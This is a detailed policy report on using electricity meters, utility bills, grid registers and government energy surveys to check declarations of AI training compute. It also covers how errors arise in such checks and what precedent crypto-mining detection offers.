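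The number of operations a chip can perform also depends on the number format. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin datasheet lists a peak training speed per chip of 35 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 4-bit numbers, 17.5 × 10¹⁵ on 8-bit numbers and 4 × 10¹⁵ on 16-bit numbers. A declaration that leaves out the number format could therefore be off by a factor of almost nine.

Chips may also do more operations than the model requires. To save memory, a training program can discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. If a model needs 10²⁵ operations and the chips repeat a quarter of them, the hardware performs 1.25 × 10²⁵. The company could honestly declare either number, so the rules have to specify which one to report.

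Even the same training task can use different amounts of energy. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) describes training an image classifier on an eight-H100 server, where processing 4,096 images at a time instead of 512 cut the total energy to a quarter. An inspector who assumed a fixed amount of energy per training run could mistake one inefficient run for four efficient ones.

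### The largest sources of error

The table shows how much each uncertainty could change the capacity implied by the same meter reading.

| Source of uncertainty | Range considered | Effect on implied capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Chip type | H100 or Rubin | 5.4 times |
| Server load | 60% to 100% of maximum power | 1.7 times |
| PUE | 1.09 to 1.44 | 1.3 times |
| Non-AI equipment | None, or 14% on top of the AI servers | 1.14 times |
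| Idle chips | About a tenth of maximum power each, or none if switched off | No upper limit |

Idle chips are last because they hardly affect the estimate of operations performed. But they are the hardest problem when estimating capacity, since unplugged chips add capacity without using any electricity.

**Server load.** The server that Latif and colleagues tested never drew more than about 8.4 kW, 18 percent below its rated maximum, even with its chips almost fully used. At 8.4 kW per server, the example site would have 79,000 H100s instead of 65,000. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) combined these measurements with data from training runs on many servers. Average power never exceeded 76 percent of the maximum, and estimates based on maximum power were wrong by 27 to 37 percent.

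The paper's own model reduced the average error to about 11 percent, but it predicts power from the number of operations. An inspector would need to estimate operations from power, which is probably less accurate near full load, where power levels off and a small difference in watts could mean a large difference in operations. The measurements cover only H100 servers during training.

Epoch AI says that data centers typically average 60 to 80 percent of their power capacity because of idle time and maintenance. The 60 percent case is therefore realistic for a whole site, even though a server busy with training usually draws more.

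**PUE.** The low end of the range is Google's 2025 average, and the high end is the Uptime Institute's average for data centers of at least 30 MW, both cited in Epoch AI's *Methodology*. At the example site, computing equipment would use 92 MW with Google's figure and 69 MW with the Uptime Institute's. PUE also depends on what a company counts as computing equipment. Newkirk and colleagues note that server fans usually count, although they only provide cooling.

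**Non-AI equipment.** Epoch AI assumes that a site's computing equipment uses 1.14 times as much power as its AI servers. In the example, this lowers the estimate from 65,000 H100s to 57,000. The 1.14 figure is meant for dedicated AI sites. At a data center that also hosts email and websites, the AI servers could be a small part of the load.

**Idle chips.** *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) reports that an idle H100 draws 72.5 watts, compared with a maximum of 700. The tested servers also had one ordinary processor for every two H100s, which drew 64.1 watts when idle. Leaving out smaller parts, 10,000 idle H100s would therefore add about 1.3 MW to the example site's meter reading, including cooling. Nobody would notice this in a 100 MW total, although 10,000 chips are 15 percent of the computing capacity of a site with 65,000.

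### Why electricity gives a limit or a range

Unlike burning coal, computation leaves nothing behind that shows how much of it took place. Nearly all the electricity that enters a data center turns into heat, whether the chips trained a model, repeated useless calculations or sat idle while electric heaters drew the power. An inspector could therefore account for all the energy a site used without learning how much computation it did.

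The useful limits on computing per unit of electricity come from the best equipment available, and they change with each new generation. Physics also sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, but today's chips use so much more that this minimum isn't a practical limit.

A 100 MW site of Rubin chips, running all year at NVIDIA's peak rate for a site that size, would perform 2.2 × 10²⁸ operations on 8-bit numbers. If those are the most efficient chips available, a company that claims 10²⁹ operations on that much electricity has almost certainly overstated its figure. An inspector should leave some margin, because chips can exceed their rated efficiency when they run more slowly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that power rises faster than computing speed as a chip's clock speeds up.

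The meter is most useful for catching declarations that are too low when the chip type is certain. Suppose the company declares 20,000 H100s at the 100 MW site. At maximum power and a PUE of 1.2, those chips account for at most 31 MW. The other 69 MW might come from undeclared chips, ordinary servers or a cryptocurrency mine, but the company has to explain it. If it had declared 60,000 H100s, the unexplained power would be only 8 MW, which a higher PUE or some non-AI equipment could easily explain.

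An electricity meter reading can't set an upper limit on the number of chips at a site. A company could store another 50,000 chips there without plugging them in, and the reading would be the same.

### Records that narrow the range

A chip inventory removes the largest uncertainty. Inspectors can compare serial numbers with purchase records and open a random selection of servers, as a verifier checks a random selection of coal trains. This would reveal Rubin chips listed as H100s. It wouldn't reveal chips in an unlisted building, so inspectors also have to check that the list of rooms is complete.

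Submeters measure the AI servers separately from cooling and other equipment, so the inspector no longer has to assume a PUE. Suppose the inventory lists only H100s, the submeter readings average 80 MW, and the company can show that the servers were training all year. Newkirk and colleagues (2026) report that servers average 70 to 80 percent of their maximum power during training. The site would then have 78,000 to 90,000 working chips, or 84,000 plus or minus about 7 percent. Without proof of training, the inspector would have to use the 60 to 100 percent range for server load, which gives 63,000 to 105,000 chips.

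Hourly readings help account for idle time. Suppose the site averages 100 MW but reaches 130 MW in its busiest hour. An H100 server draws at most 8.5 kW in the same 2026 paper, so at a PUE of 1.2 the site would need at least 102,000 H100s to reach 130 MW. Using the yearly average would give a minimum of only 78,000. PUE may be higher in a hot hour, so readings from the server submeters would be safer.

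The daily pattern of power use is also some evidence of what the chips are doing. Power use is flat from hour to hour during a large training run, while inference probably follows the daily habits of users. This evidence is weak because a company can fill quiet hours with other work, or train at night when fewer users need the chips.

Design documents show how many chips can run at once. According to the 2026 paper, a site for 100,000 H100s needs a design load of about 131 MW because its power system must cover every server at maximum power, cooling on a very hot day and a 5 percent margin. If the documents show 131 MW of power and cooling capacity, the company can't run 150,000 H100s at full load there.

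Design figures are a poor substitute for meter readings. Li and colleagues describe a site with ten AI servers and a design capacity of 180 kW, but the computing equipment drew only about 54.5 kW. Treating the design capacity as consumption would overstate the site's electricity use more than threefold.

### How Epoch AI estimates compute

Epoch AI usually has no access to a site's electricity meter, so it estimates the power capacity from outside. When it doesn't know how many chips a site has, it takes these steps:

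1. It counts the cooling units in satellite images and estimates the capacity of each from features such as the number and size of its fans.
2. It converts the total cooling capacity into power for computing equipment, or IT power, after allowing for heat from other sources such as power supplies and lighting.
3. It divides the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and other computing equipment.
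4. It multiplies the number of chips by their peak 8-bit performance and divides by that of an H100.

To get the site's total power, it multiplies the IT power by a peak PUE, normally 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others. It also looks for company announcements and for permits, which often state the capacity of backup generators.

The chip type is often unknown as well. Epoch AI then infers it from estimates of which chips the company owned at the time, assuming that chips enter service about three months after their sale.

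For a site with 100 MW of capacity, a PUE of 1.2 and only H100s, the method gives about 57,000 chips. If the site instead averages 100 MW, and that is 60 to 80 percent of its capacity, the estimate rises to 72,000 to 96,000 chips. Assuming that every server at the same site trains all year at an average of 7.3 kW gives about 91,000 chips, or 80,000 after allowing for other computing equipment, which agrees fairly well with that range.

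Epoch AI says that 80 percent of its IT power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 MW, the range is 71 to 140 MW. Equipment specifications suggest that the cooling estimate could be wrong by a factor of two, but Epoch AI hasn't seen errors that large in practice. When it could compare the model's estimates with other figures, the estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of those figures. This comparison may slightly overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI adjusted the model using the same reference data.

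For the Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, figures from six sources range from 139 to 190 MW of total power per building, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW. Its model gave a much worse result for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin when Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The result was 1,500 MW, which Epoch AI recognized as unrealistic for a building of that size.

The factor of 1.4 applies to power, and the error in compute can be larger. If Epoch AI assumed Rubin chips at a site that still used H100s, its compute estimate would be more than five times too high even if the power figure were correct.

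### What the verification papers claim

Several papers propose measuring power use as one way to check whether countries are following an AI agreement. They assume that a government may be trying to cheat, so their conclusions are more cautious than an ordinary company audit would require.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) are the most optimistic. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, they argue that a monitor who can measure the energy reaching a data center reasonably well should be able to convert it into an approximate number of operations and judge whether the site is larger than allowed. The monitor could install measuring devices or get grid data through espionage.

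Coarse measurements of electricity use may catch only large violations, and converting electricity use to compute needs more research. Operators could also evade the check, for example by putting a data center inside a power plant. The check works for a site that uses ten times its permitted power, but the compute estimate could be off by a factor of five if the monitor doesn't know which chips the site uses. The number of operations performed is also a poor measure of a site's size, because a large site may have been idle for most of the year.

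*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes mainly tracking chips. Few companies make advanced chips, which makes the supply chain easier to monitor, and several smaller data centers can work together on one training run. Inspectors would count the chips at each site and use cameras to check that none leave. This avoids having to estimate the number of chips from electricity use, but it requires much more access than reading a meter.

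Inspectors can know where the chips are without knowing what they are running. Scher and Thiergart think a training run would be difficult to recognize from its power use if a government were trying to disguise it. Recognizing one might become feasible if inspectors could temporarily see the site's code and record the power pattern of each known task. The method would still depend on the operator not inventing a new disguise after the inspectors left.

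Baker and colleagues examine this measurement in the most detail. In one of their proposals, inspectors estimate total operations by multiplying the chips' power at each moment by their operations per joule and adding up the results. The number of operations per joule depends on clock speed, temperature, the type of operation and how often the chip fetches data from memory. Baker and colleagues think it may be possible to model this number accurately for a given task, but that helps only if the inspector knows the task, which is part of what the company declares.

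The measurements may therefore fit several tasks, each with a different number of operations, and a company could exploit this. Suppose one server's power use fits either 100 units of training or 200 of inference, and another's fits either 200 of training or 100 of inference. The company declares 100 units of training on the first server and 100 of inference on the second, but actually does 200 of inference on the first and 200 of training on the second, hiding 100 units of each. Baker and colleagues suggest accepting only declarations in which the servers are used almost as efficiently as possible, which would rule out this declaration.

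Strict assumptions can also make honest companies appear to be hiding compute. To leave no room for hidden work, inspectors would assume high chip utilization. If they assume 50 percent and a company achieves 35, about 30 percent of the expected compute will appear to be missing. Baker and colleagues propose assuming a realistic utilization instead of an extreme one, and helping companies reach it.

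Counting chip-hours is simpler than counting operations. Baker and colleagues suggest putting electricity meters on the power distribution units that supply the servers. A company would then have to account for the hours in which its chips were running. The meters alone would show that a server was busy for 700 hours in a month, but not what it was doing. Inspectors could check that the declared work was real by rerunning parts of it on computers they trust.

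Meters that each cover less equipment reduce the error because they exclude other devices, but they cost more to install. A few standard meters can cover an entire data center, whereas measuring individual chips may require redesigning thousands of servers. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators. Baker and colleagues conclude that, without substantial further research, a company or government could probably still get around checks based on these meters.

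## Which electricity and grid records could test a compute declaration

An inspector who can't install meters at a data center has to rely on records that others keep for their own purposes. Utilities measure electricity to bill for it, grid operators list large customers for planning, and statistical offices collect yearly totals, but hardly any of these records include chip counts.

| Record | Who makes it | What it measures | Who can normally see it | Error it can reveal |
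|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility bill | The utility | Monthly energy and peak demand | The utility and its customer | Running chips left out of the declaration |
| Interval meter data | The utility | Energy used every hour or 15 minutes | The utility and its customer | A false start date, or a peak too high for the declared chips |
| Interconnection record | The utility, from the developer's application | Location, maximum power and timetable | The utility, the grid operator and sometimes the state | A planned site missing from the declaration |
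| Register of large loads | The grid operator, from utilities' reports | Location, power supply and planned growth | States, utilities and regulators | An existing large site missing from the declaration |
| Government survey | A statistical office, from operators' answers | Yearly energy and site characteristics | Statisticians, while others see totals | Declarations too low for the industry as a whole |
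| Company disclosure | The company | Electricity use of the whole company | Anyone | Declared computing that needs more electricity than the company used |

### Requested, contracted, built and used power

A data center can have four different power figures. A developer might request 300 MW, sign a contract for 200 MW, build power and cooling equipment for 150 MW and use 100 MW on average. Suppose an inspector converts each figure to chips, assuming H100 servers at maximum power and a PUE of 1.2:

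| Figure | Power | Where to find it | Implied H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | 300 MW | The application to the utility | 196,000 |
| Contracted | 200 MW | The service agreement | 131,000 |
| Built | 150 MW | Permits and design documents | 98,000 |
| Used | 100 MW | The meter | 65,000 |

If the company declared 65,000 H100s, an inspector who used the application would think the company was hiding two-thirds of its chips. The utility may have accurate records of all four figures, so the inspector has to find out which figure a given document contains.

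The contracted figure is a useful upper limit because the site can't draw more than 200 MW from the grid without breaching the agreement. Contracts also often allow the load to grow in stages, so they can test a declaration about next year's capacity.

Some contracts make the customer pay for power it doesn't use. In 2025, the utility AEP Ohio began requiring large new data centers to pay for at least 85 percent of the power they reserve. Under such a contract, a site that reserved 200 MW and peaked at 130 MW would pay for 170 MW. The inspector therefore needs the metered demand, which can be far below the billed demand.

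Few records follow a project through all these stages. *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the US Department of Energy asked for a way to track continuously whether a project enters service or its developer delays, shrinks or cancels it. The department wanted the customers who cause new power plants to be built to pay for them, but an inspector could use the same record to see which planned sites exist.

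### Utility bills and interval meters

The meter at a large site is usually accurate to within about half a percent. Larger errors tend to come from how the meter is set up. Transformers reduce the site's current to a level the meter can handle, and the utility multiplies the reading to get the site's actual electricity use. If the multiplier should be 400 and someone enters 300, every bill is 25 percent too low, so the utility has a strong reason to find the mistake.

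A bigger problem is that the bills may not cover the whole site. A campus can have several connections and accounts, much as a coal plant can have several suppliers. If the 100 MW site has four accounts of 25 MW each and the company hands over three bills, the inspector sees only 75 MW. The inspector can rule this out only if the utility lists every account at the address. Even then, power from generators on the site may not appear on any utility bill.

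The name on a utility account may not identify the AI developer, because many developers rent space or computing from other companies, and the landlord or cloud company pays the utility. One building's bill can cover five tenants, only one of which trains AI models. The inspector needs the landlord's submeter readings and should compare their sum with the utility's bill. If the tenants' meters add up to 60 MW and the building uses 100 MW at a PUE of 1.2, about 23 MW of computing equipment is missing from the landlord's readings.

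Interval data can also test a declared start date. Suppose a company declares that 20,000 H100s began running on July 1, but the site's hourly load rose by 25 MW on April 1 and stayed there. Those chips would add roughly 22 to 31 MW, including cooling, so the company probably started them three months before the date it declared. This test would miss new chips that replace old servers and use the same power.

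### Why connection queues overstate future load

Interconnection records cover sites that don't use any electricity yet. Each request states the site's location, maximum power and timetable. Utilities often add up the requests to estimate future load, but these totals are usually much too high.

Developers file more requests than they need because getting power can take years. A place in the queue makes land more valuable, and if applying is cheap, a developer can apply to several utilities and build wherever it gets power first. PJM (2025), the company that runs the grid across 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC, notes that local utilities and transmission owners handle these requests. A utility in Ohio may have no way of knowing that its applicant has also applied in Virginia.

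Suppose ten developers each plan one 300 MW campus:

| Step | Power |
|---|---|
| Each developer applies to three utilities | 9,000 MW |
| Duplicates removed | 3,000 MW |
| Six of the ten find a tenant and financing | 1,800 MW |
| They build 80% of what they requested | 1,440 MW |
| The sites use 70% of what they built, on average | About 1,000 MW |

The queue is nine times the eventual load, although every developer wanted to build the campus described in its application. Duplicates are also harder to remove than the table implies. Two developers may be competing for the same AI company as a tenant, so their requests have different names and addresses even though only one campus will be needed.

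The effect may be large. AEP Ohio's data center requests fell by more than half, from about 30,000 to 13,000 MW, after the 85 percent rule made it expensive to keep a request. Some of the withdrawn projects may have been serious and moved to a cheaper utility, so the 17,000 MW drop isn't a precise measure of speculation.

In December 2025, the grid operator PJM (2025) wrote that its review of large loads had produced a significantly lower forecast than utilities had submitted. PJM still expected demand to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centers accounting for 30 GW, according to the American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities.

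Large-load queues could become more reliable. In June 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, ordered six regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for large loads. The law firm Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) describes their replies, which include requirements for deposits and proof that a project is ready. The grid operator PJM named speculative requests as one of the problems it wanted to solve, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*.

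A missing power request may be more useful for checking a compute declaration than an existing one. A 300 MW request is weak evidence that a company will have 300 MW of computing. But if a company says it will open a 300 MW site next year and no utility has received a request for it, the claim is probably false unless the site will produce its own power.

### The register of large loads and the reliability standard

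FERC approved a register of large loads for PJM's region on October 9, 2026. The register covers users of 50 MW or more and lists each site's location, capacity supply, planned growth and other operating details, according to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers 'Maximum Gen Alert'*. The register started on October 12, and utilities must supply its data, according to FOX 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*.

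FERC rejected most of the plan that the register was meant to support. In an emergency, PJM had wanted to cut power first to new large loads that hadn't brought their own supply. FERC found that this intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). PJM can still list the large loads, but it can't use the list as planned.

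The register is a good way to look for sites missing from a declaration because its data comes from utilities and covers both existing and new loads. Its figures for planned growth are less independent, since utilities get them mainly from customers. In November, PJM proposed using the register to set a baseline for each site's current service and studying any increase. FERC was asked to decide within 120 days. If FERC approves, there will be a record of any site that outgrows its baseline.

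Too much computing fits below the threshold, though. NVIDIA's figures for a 100 MW Rubin site imply that a 49 MW site could hold about 173,000 H100-equivalents and stay off the register. When H100s were the best chips available, a 49 MW site could have held about 32,000. More computing fits under a fixed megawatt threshold with each generation of chips, so an AI agreement that used one would have to keep lowering it.

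The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, is working on the related problem of data centers disconnecting suddenly when the voltage dips. Losing hundreds of megawatts of load at once can destabilize the grid. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, NERC issued its highest-level alert about computing loads on May 4, 2026, after finding that grid companies mostly lacked adequate procedures for them. That summer it took comments on a draft paper about how large loads should behave during such disturbances, according to a PJM compliance update (2026).

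NERC has since submitted a standard to FERC for computing loads of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kilovolts or more, according to the Taiwanese news service 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). That report is second-hand, and FERC may not approve the standard. The standard is meant to keep the grid stable, but it could also help inspectors. For example, if a site drops off the grid during a fault, the grid operator's instruments show how much power it was using a second earlier. A high reading would cast doubt on a company's declaration that the site was idle.

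### The US survey of data centers

The US government doesn't yet regularly count the electricity that data centers use. On March 25, 2026, EIA, the government's energy statistics office, started three voluntary pilot studies in Texas, Washington State and the area around Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. EIA (2026) identified 196 companies in these areas and planned to ask each for data on at least one site, including its energy sources, electricity consumption, site characteristics, servers and cooling. If companies could choose which site to report, they may have chosen their most efficient or best documented one, so the answers may not represent these areas.

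EIA's head, Tristan Abbey, called the pilots "a data exploration exercise" in Reuters' *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use*. EIA (2026) told Senator Elizabeth Warren in a letter of April 9 that the approval it used for the pilots required them to be voluntary. In the same letter, EIA said it planned to develop a mandatory survey, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Energy Information Administration announces plans for a mandatory data center survey* (2026).

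EIA proposed the national survey, Form EIA-872, in the Federal Register on November 27. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) gives the main details:

- The survey would cover data centers with at least 1 MW of design capacity for computing equipment.
- EIA expects 1,400 respondents, who would each file once a year and spend about 8.7 hours on it.
- The first survey would run in 2027 and collect data for 2026.
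- Comments are open until January 26, 2027, and the form still needs approval from the White House budget office.
- The notice doesn't state whether answering would be mandatory.

The 1 MW threshold is low enough to cover most sites that matter for large-scale AI. One megawatt of computing equipment could supply about 780 H100s, or Rubin chips equivalent to roughly 4,000 H100s. According to 商傳媒, a campus whose buildings share power and cooling would also count as a data center. That would make it harder to avoid the survey by splitting a site into small buildings.

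The notice describes the questions only in general terms, as covering energy consumption and energy-related physical and operational characteristics. The final form would be much more useful for testing declared compute if it collected data on the main unknowns in converting power to chips: the electricity used by computing equipment alone, the peak load and built capacity, the number of AI chips of each model, and the number switched off. It should also record each tenant and its power use, which would connect a site's electricity to the company that declares the compute.

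The pilots' questions about servers may cover some of this. A company can fill in totals from its own records in 8.7 hours, but that is probably too little time for a careful inventory of a large campus.

Utilities may provide a second source through Form EIA-861, a yearly survey in which they report their customers and sales. It is one of ten surveys that EIA (2025) sends to companies that produce, deliver and sell electricity. In early December, 商傳媒 reported that Congress had passed a bipartisan affordability and jobs bill on December 1 that would require EIA to add computing sites to the form. The article doesn't mention the president's signature, so it is safer to treat the change as pending.

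If both changes happen, EIA will have figures from both the seller and the buyer, as European regulators do for fuel sold to large factories. Suppose a utility reports selling 900 million kWh to a data center and the operator reports buying 700 million. Someone would have to explain the difference of 200 million kWh, which could run about 15,000 H100s at full power for a year. EIA can compare figures for each site only if utilities report sites separately. A total for all the data centers in a utility's area would be a much weaker test.

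### The European reporting scheme

The EU started earlier and asks for more detail. Under a 2024 regulation, data centers whose installed computing equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kW must report to a European database every year. Among other things, they report that power demand, their total energy use and the energy used by the computing equipment.

These three numbers can be checked against each other, which a utility bill alone doesn't allow. Suppose an operator reports 20 MW of installed computing power, 131 million kWh of total energy and 105 million kWh for computing. The computing equipment then averaged 12 MW over the year, or 60 percent of its capacity, and the PUE was 1.25. If the operator had reported 140 million kWh for computing, the PUE would be below 1, which is impossible. If it had reported 200 million kWh for both total energy and computing, the equipment would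 have averaged 23 MW, more than the installed 20 MW.

The scheme also collects data on server capacity, but relies mostly on manufacturers' benchmark results. These benchmarks test ordinary processors, memory and storage, so a server with eight H100s could score about the same as one without any. Europe's figure for computing capacity therefore largely leaves out AI chips.

Probably well under half of the data centers covered by the rules reported in the first round, which collected data for 2023. With so many reports missing, an inspector can't use the total to test whether an industry's declarations are too low, or treat a missing report as evidence that a site doesn't exist. The data that did arrive is hard to judge because operators measure and submit it themselves, and no accredited verifier checks it as one would for a power plant's emissions. An inspector could use the arithmetic above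 to catch an operator who mixes up units, but not one who leaves a building out of every line.

### Company disclosures

Many large technology companies publish their yearly electricity use, but usually as one figure for the whole company. ARI gives the example of Amazon, whose figure can combine the electricity used by its data centers and its grocery stores.

A company's total electricity use can set an upper limit on what its own data centers used. If a company reports using 30 billion kWh in total but declares computing that would need 40 billion, either the declaration is wrong or the electricity figure leaves something out. Rented sites are a common omission, since the tenant may leave their electricity for the landlord to report. An AI developer that rents nearly all its computing might report little more electricity than its offices use.

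An understated declaration is harder to detect. If the same company declares computing that needs only 10 billion kWh, the other 20 billion could have gone to warehouses, ordinary cloud services or undeclared chips. ARI's *Information is Power* (2026) argues for mandatory reporting to EIA and registration of large loads with NERC, which would at least separate the data centers' electricity use from that of the shops.

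### How much current estimates depend on assumed load

Without meter readings, researchers have to estimate how much electricity data centers use. A Harvard-led study published in November 2026 estimated that 403 US hyperscale data centers, the very large sites built for cloud and AI companies, use about 82 TWh (billion kWh) a year, with a range of 68 to 99 TWh. Using 82 TWh a year means drawing an average of 9.4 GW in total, or 23 MW per site.

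A site-by-site estimate usually starts with each site's power capacity and assumes an average load, which is the share of that capacity the site uses. If the 403 sites had 14 GW of capacity between them, they would use 68 TWh a year at an average load of 55 percent and 99 TWh at 81 percent. Both loads are plausible, so even exact capacity figures for every site could leave a range as wide as the study's.

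Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory used a different method for its 2024 report. The researchers used sales data to estimate how many servers, storage drives and network devices were in service, multiplied each count by the device's average power, and added cooling and electrical losses for each type of data center. The estimate for 2023, which excluded cryptocurrency, was 176 TWh, or 4.4 percent of US electricity consumption, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026).

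The two totals don't contradict each other, because Berkeley's covers everything from server rooms in offices to hyperscale sites. The site-based method can miss a building. Berkeley's equipment-based method doesn't show where the equipment is, and its count may still include a server bought in 2019 and unplugged in 2022.

Both methods need an assumption about load. *Nine Ways to Address the Energy Impacts of AI Data Centers* (2026) takes two such figures from Berkeley's report, 50 percent of capacity for a hyperscale site and 80 percent for an AI training site. At those loads, a 200 MW hyperscale site and a 125 MW training site would each use 876 million kWh a year. An analyst who mistook the training site for a hyperscale one would estimate 548 million kWh, which is 37 percent too low.

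An inspector also has to avoid a circular check. Berkeley's method estimates electricity use from the number of chips, so working backward from its result would mostly reproduce the chip count the researchers started with. The same applies to any electricity estimate based on chip sales. Adding up real meter readings would avoid this problem, which is the best argument for using Form EIA-872 to check declared compute.

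### Who may see the records

The records that could best test a single company's declaration are mostly confidential. Under a 2018 law on statistical confidentiality, EIA would publish the new survey's results only as totals. The law also restricts individual answers to statistical purposes, so another US agency couldn't use them to accuse a company of a false declaration. This protection makes companies more likely to answer honestly. EIA gives some outside researchers access to confidential data under security agreements, but only to build statistical evidence, and testing a named company's declaration would hardly qualify.

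Form EIA-861 may be more useful, because EIA publishes most of its data under each utility's name. If a small utility serves only one data center, the utility's total for computing sites would reveal that site's consumption, unless EIA withholds the figure.

PJM's register is somewhat more open. The American Public Power Association reports that states, utilities and regulators can get the data, subject to confidentiality rules. GridBeyond, an energy technology company, reports that PJM's board also wanted to publish relevant information as far as those rules allow. The EU publishes national and EU-wide totals but keeps the reports on individual data centers confidential.

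Companies have some good reasons to keep their power records secret. A competitor can use hourly data to work out when a large training run started and how quickly a site is growing, and a detailed map of the site's power supply would help a saboteur. An inspector could do most checks on a declared number of chips with only monthly energy use and the highest hourly load, but couldn't use them to check the exact date the chips started running.

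The simplest way to get a company's bills is with its consent. The company could authorize its utility to send them straight to the inspector, so that it never handles them itself. An AI agreement could make this consent a condition of a valid declaration. The utility would also have to confirm that it had included every account, because the company could otherwise release the bills for only some of them.

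A foreign or international inspector has no general right to any of these records and would need an agreement with the host country. A domestic auditor could read the bills and report only whether they fit the declaration. This would protect the company's data, but the foreign inspector would have to trust the auditor, and a government that wanted to hide computing could choose an auditor who would help.

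The independence of a utility's records also depends on whom the inspector suspects. A private utility's records are good evidence against a customer that understates its computing. They are much weaker evidence if the government is behind the false declaration and owns the utility, or can order it to change a bill. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem with a country's own accounts, so they take measurements themselves. At a data center, inspectors could seal and read a separate meter installed next to the utility's.

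## Finding undeclared computing sites and on-site power

An inspector checking a declaration can compare the declared figure with the records of a named site. Finding an undeclared site requires searching a whole region's records for customers that look like data centers, and most of those customers will turn out to be something else.

The search for cryptocurrency miners is the best precedent for finding undeclared computing sites. Bitcoin miners run specialized computers day and night to solve puzzles that earn them new coins, and electricity is their main operating cost. Several governments have spent years looking for miners, partly with electricity data, and have published some of their results.

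### How EIA listed 137 mining sites

By early 2024, the U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA) had identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites. According to EIA's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024), its staff found them through trade publications, company financial reports, news articles and mining companies' replies to letters from members of Congress, not through meter data.

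EIA could estimate the maximum power of 101 of these sites, which totaled 10,275 MW, or 2.3 percent of average US electricity demand. That is about 102 MW per site, so the list probably consists mostly of large companies that publicize their plans. EIA notes that small sites are hard to identify among millions of customers and that miners often move to get cheaper power.

EIA checked whether the total was plausible by comparing it with an estimate that didn't depend on finding sites. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates the electricity use of all Bitcoin mining from the network's total computing rate, which anyone can work out from Bitcoin's public records. AI has no comparable public record. Even with Bitcoin's records, Cambridge's range for the end of January 2024 ran from 9.1 to 44 GW, mainly because nobody knows how efficient the miners' machines are. The top of that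 range is nearly five times the bottom, a gap about as large as the error from mistaking Rubin chips for H100s.

EIA assumed that 38 percent of mining took place in the US, which gave an estimate of 25 to 91 TWh for US mining in 2023. If the 101 sites ran at 80 percent of their maximum, they used about 70 TWh a year, which falls within that range. At that rate, if the upper end is right, sites EIA didn't find could have used another 21 TWh. If the lower end is right, the listed sites ran at less than a third of their capacity.

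The 38 percent share was also two years old. The Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026) cites a later survey in which the US accounted for 75 percent of reported power use. The survey covered only about half of the network and assigned miners to countries by their headquarters, so it may overstate the US share.

### Why the 2024 survey stopped

EIA wanted to replace its list with a mandatory monthly survey that would run from February to July 2024. The White House budget office approved it on January 26 under an emergency procedure that skips the usual public comment period. The survey covered 82 mining companies, according to Rowe (2024), in *Texas Bitcoin miner sues feds over energy survey*.

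The mining company Riot Platforms and an industry group, the Texas Blockchain Council, sued on February 22, according to Baker McKenzie's *To end a lawsuit department of energy agrees to halt its survey* (2024). They called the data collection invasive, but their main legal argument was that EIA shouldn't have used the emergency procedure because it hadn't shown that the normal one was likely to cause public harm.

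The government settled on March 1. It withdrew the survey and agreed to destroy the data it had already collected (Rowe, 2024, *Department of Energy drops emergency survey of Bitcoin miners after legal backlash*). EIA could still propose an ordinary survey with 60 days for public comment. The settlement therefore left open whether EIA could require miners to report their electricity use, but it deprived EIA of its best source of data. In April 2026, the Congressional Research Service was still using EIA's 2024 map, which shows only the 52 sites with a known location and capacity.

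EIA has moved more slowly with data centers. Its head told Kearney of Reuters that the 2026 pilot surveys would take a phased approach.

### How Malaysia's utility looks for stolen power

Bitcoin mining is legal in Malaysia if miners pay for their electricity and pay their taxes. But the energy ministry told Parliament in November 2025 that 13,827 premises had used electricity illegally for mining between 2020 and August 2025 (Eng, 2025, *RM4.57 bil in power stolen for crypto mining since 2020, Parliament told*). The state-owned utility, Tenaga Nasional, lost 4.57 billion ringgit (about $1.1 billion), or roughly 330,000 ringgit per site.

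One of the utility's methods is like a carbon balance for electricity. According to an article on the website of the crypto exchange MEXC, the utility meters the electricity that a neighborhood transformer sends into a local circuit and compares it with the total from the customers' meters. If the transformer supplies 60,000 kWh in 30 days, the customers' meters add up to 30,000 kWh, and the wires lose 1,000 kWh as heat, then 29,000 kWh is missing, equivalent to a constant load of about 40 kW.

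The balance narrows the search to one circuit but doesn't identify the building. To find the building, officials use heat-sensing drones and handheld load sensors and follow up residents' complaints, according to Weeks, Chan and Ismail in *Bitcoin miners hunted after stealing US$1 bil of electricity from Malaysia grid*.

The sites are often tiny by AI standards. In July 2026, police in the state of Johor seized 71 machines at four premises, according to Malay Mail's *Johor police arrest three, seize 71 Bitcoin mining machines* (2026). At 2.3 kW per machine, the average in one set of Iranian seizures, the sites would have averaged about 41 kW, enough to run and cool fewer than 30 H100s.

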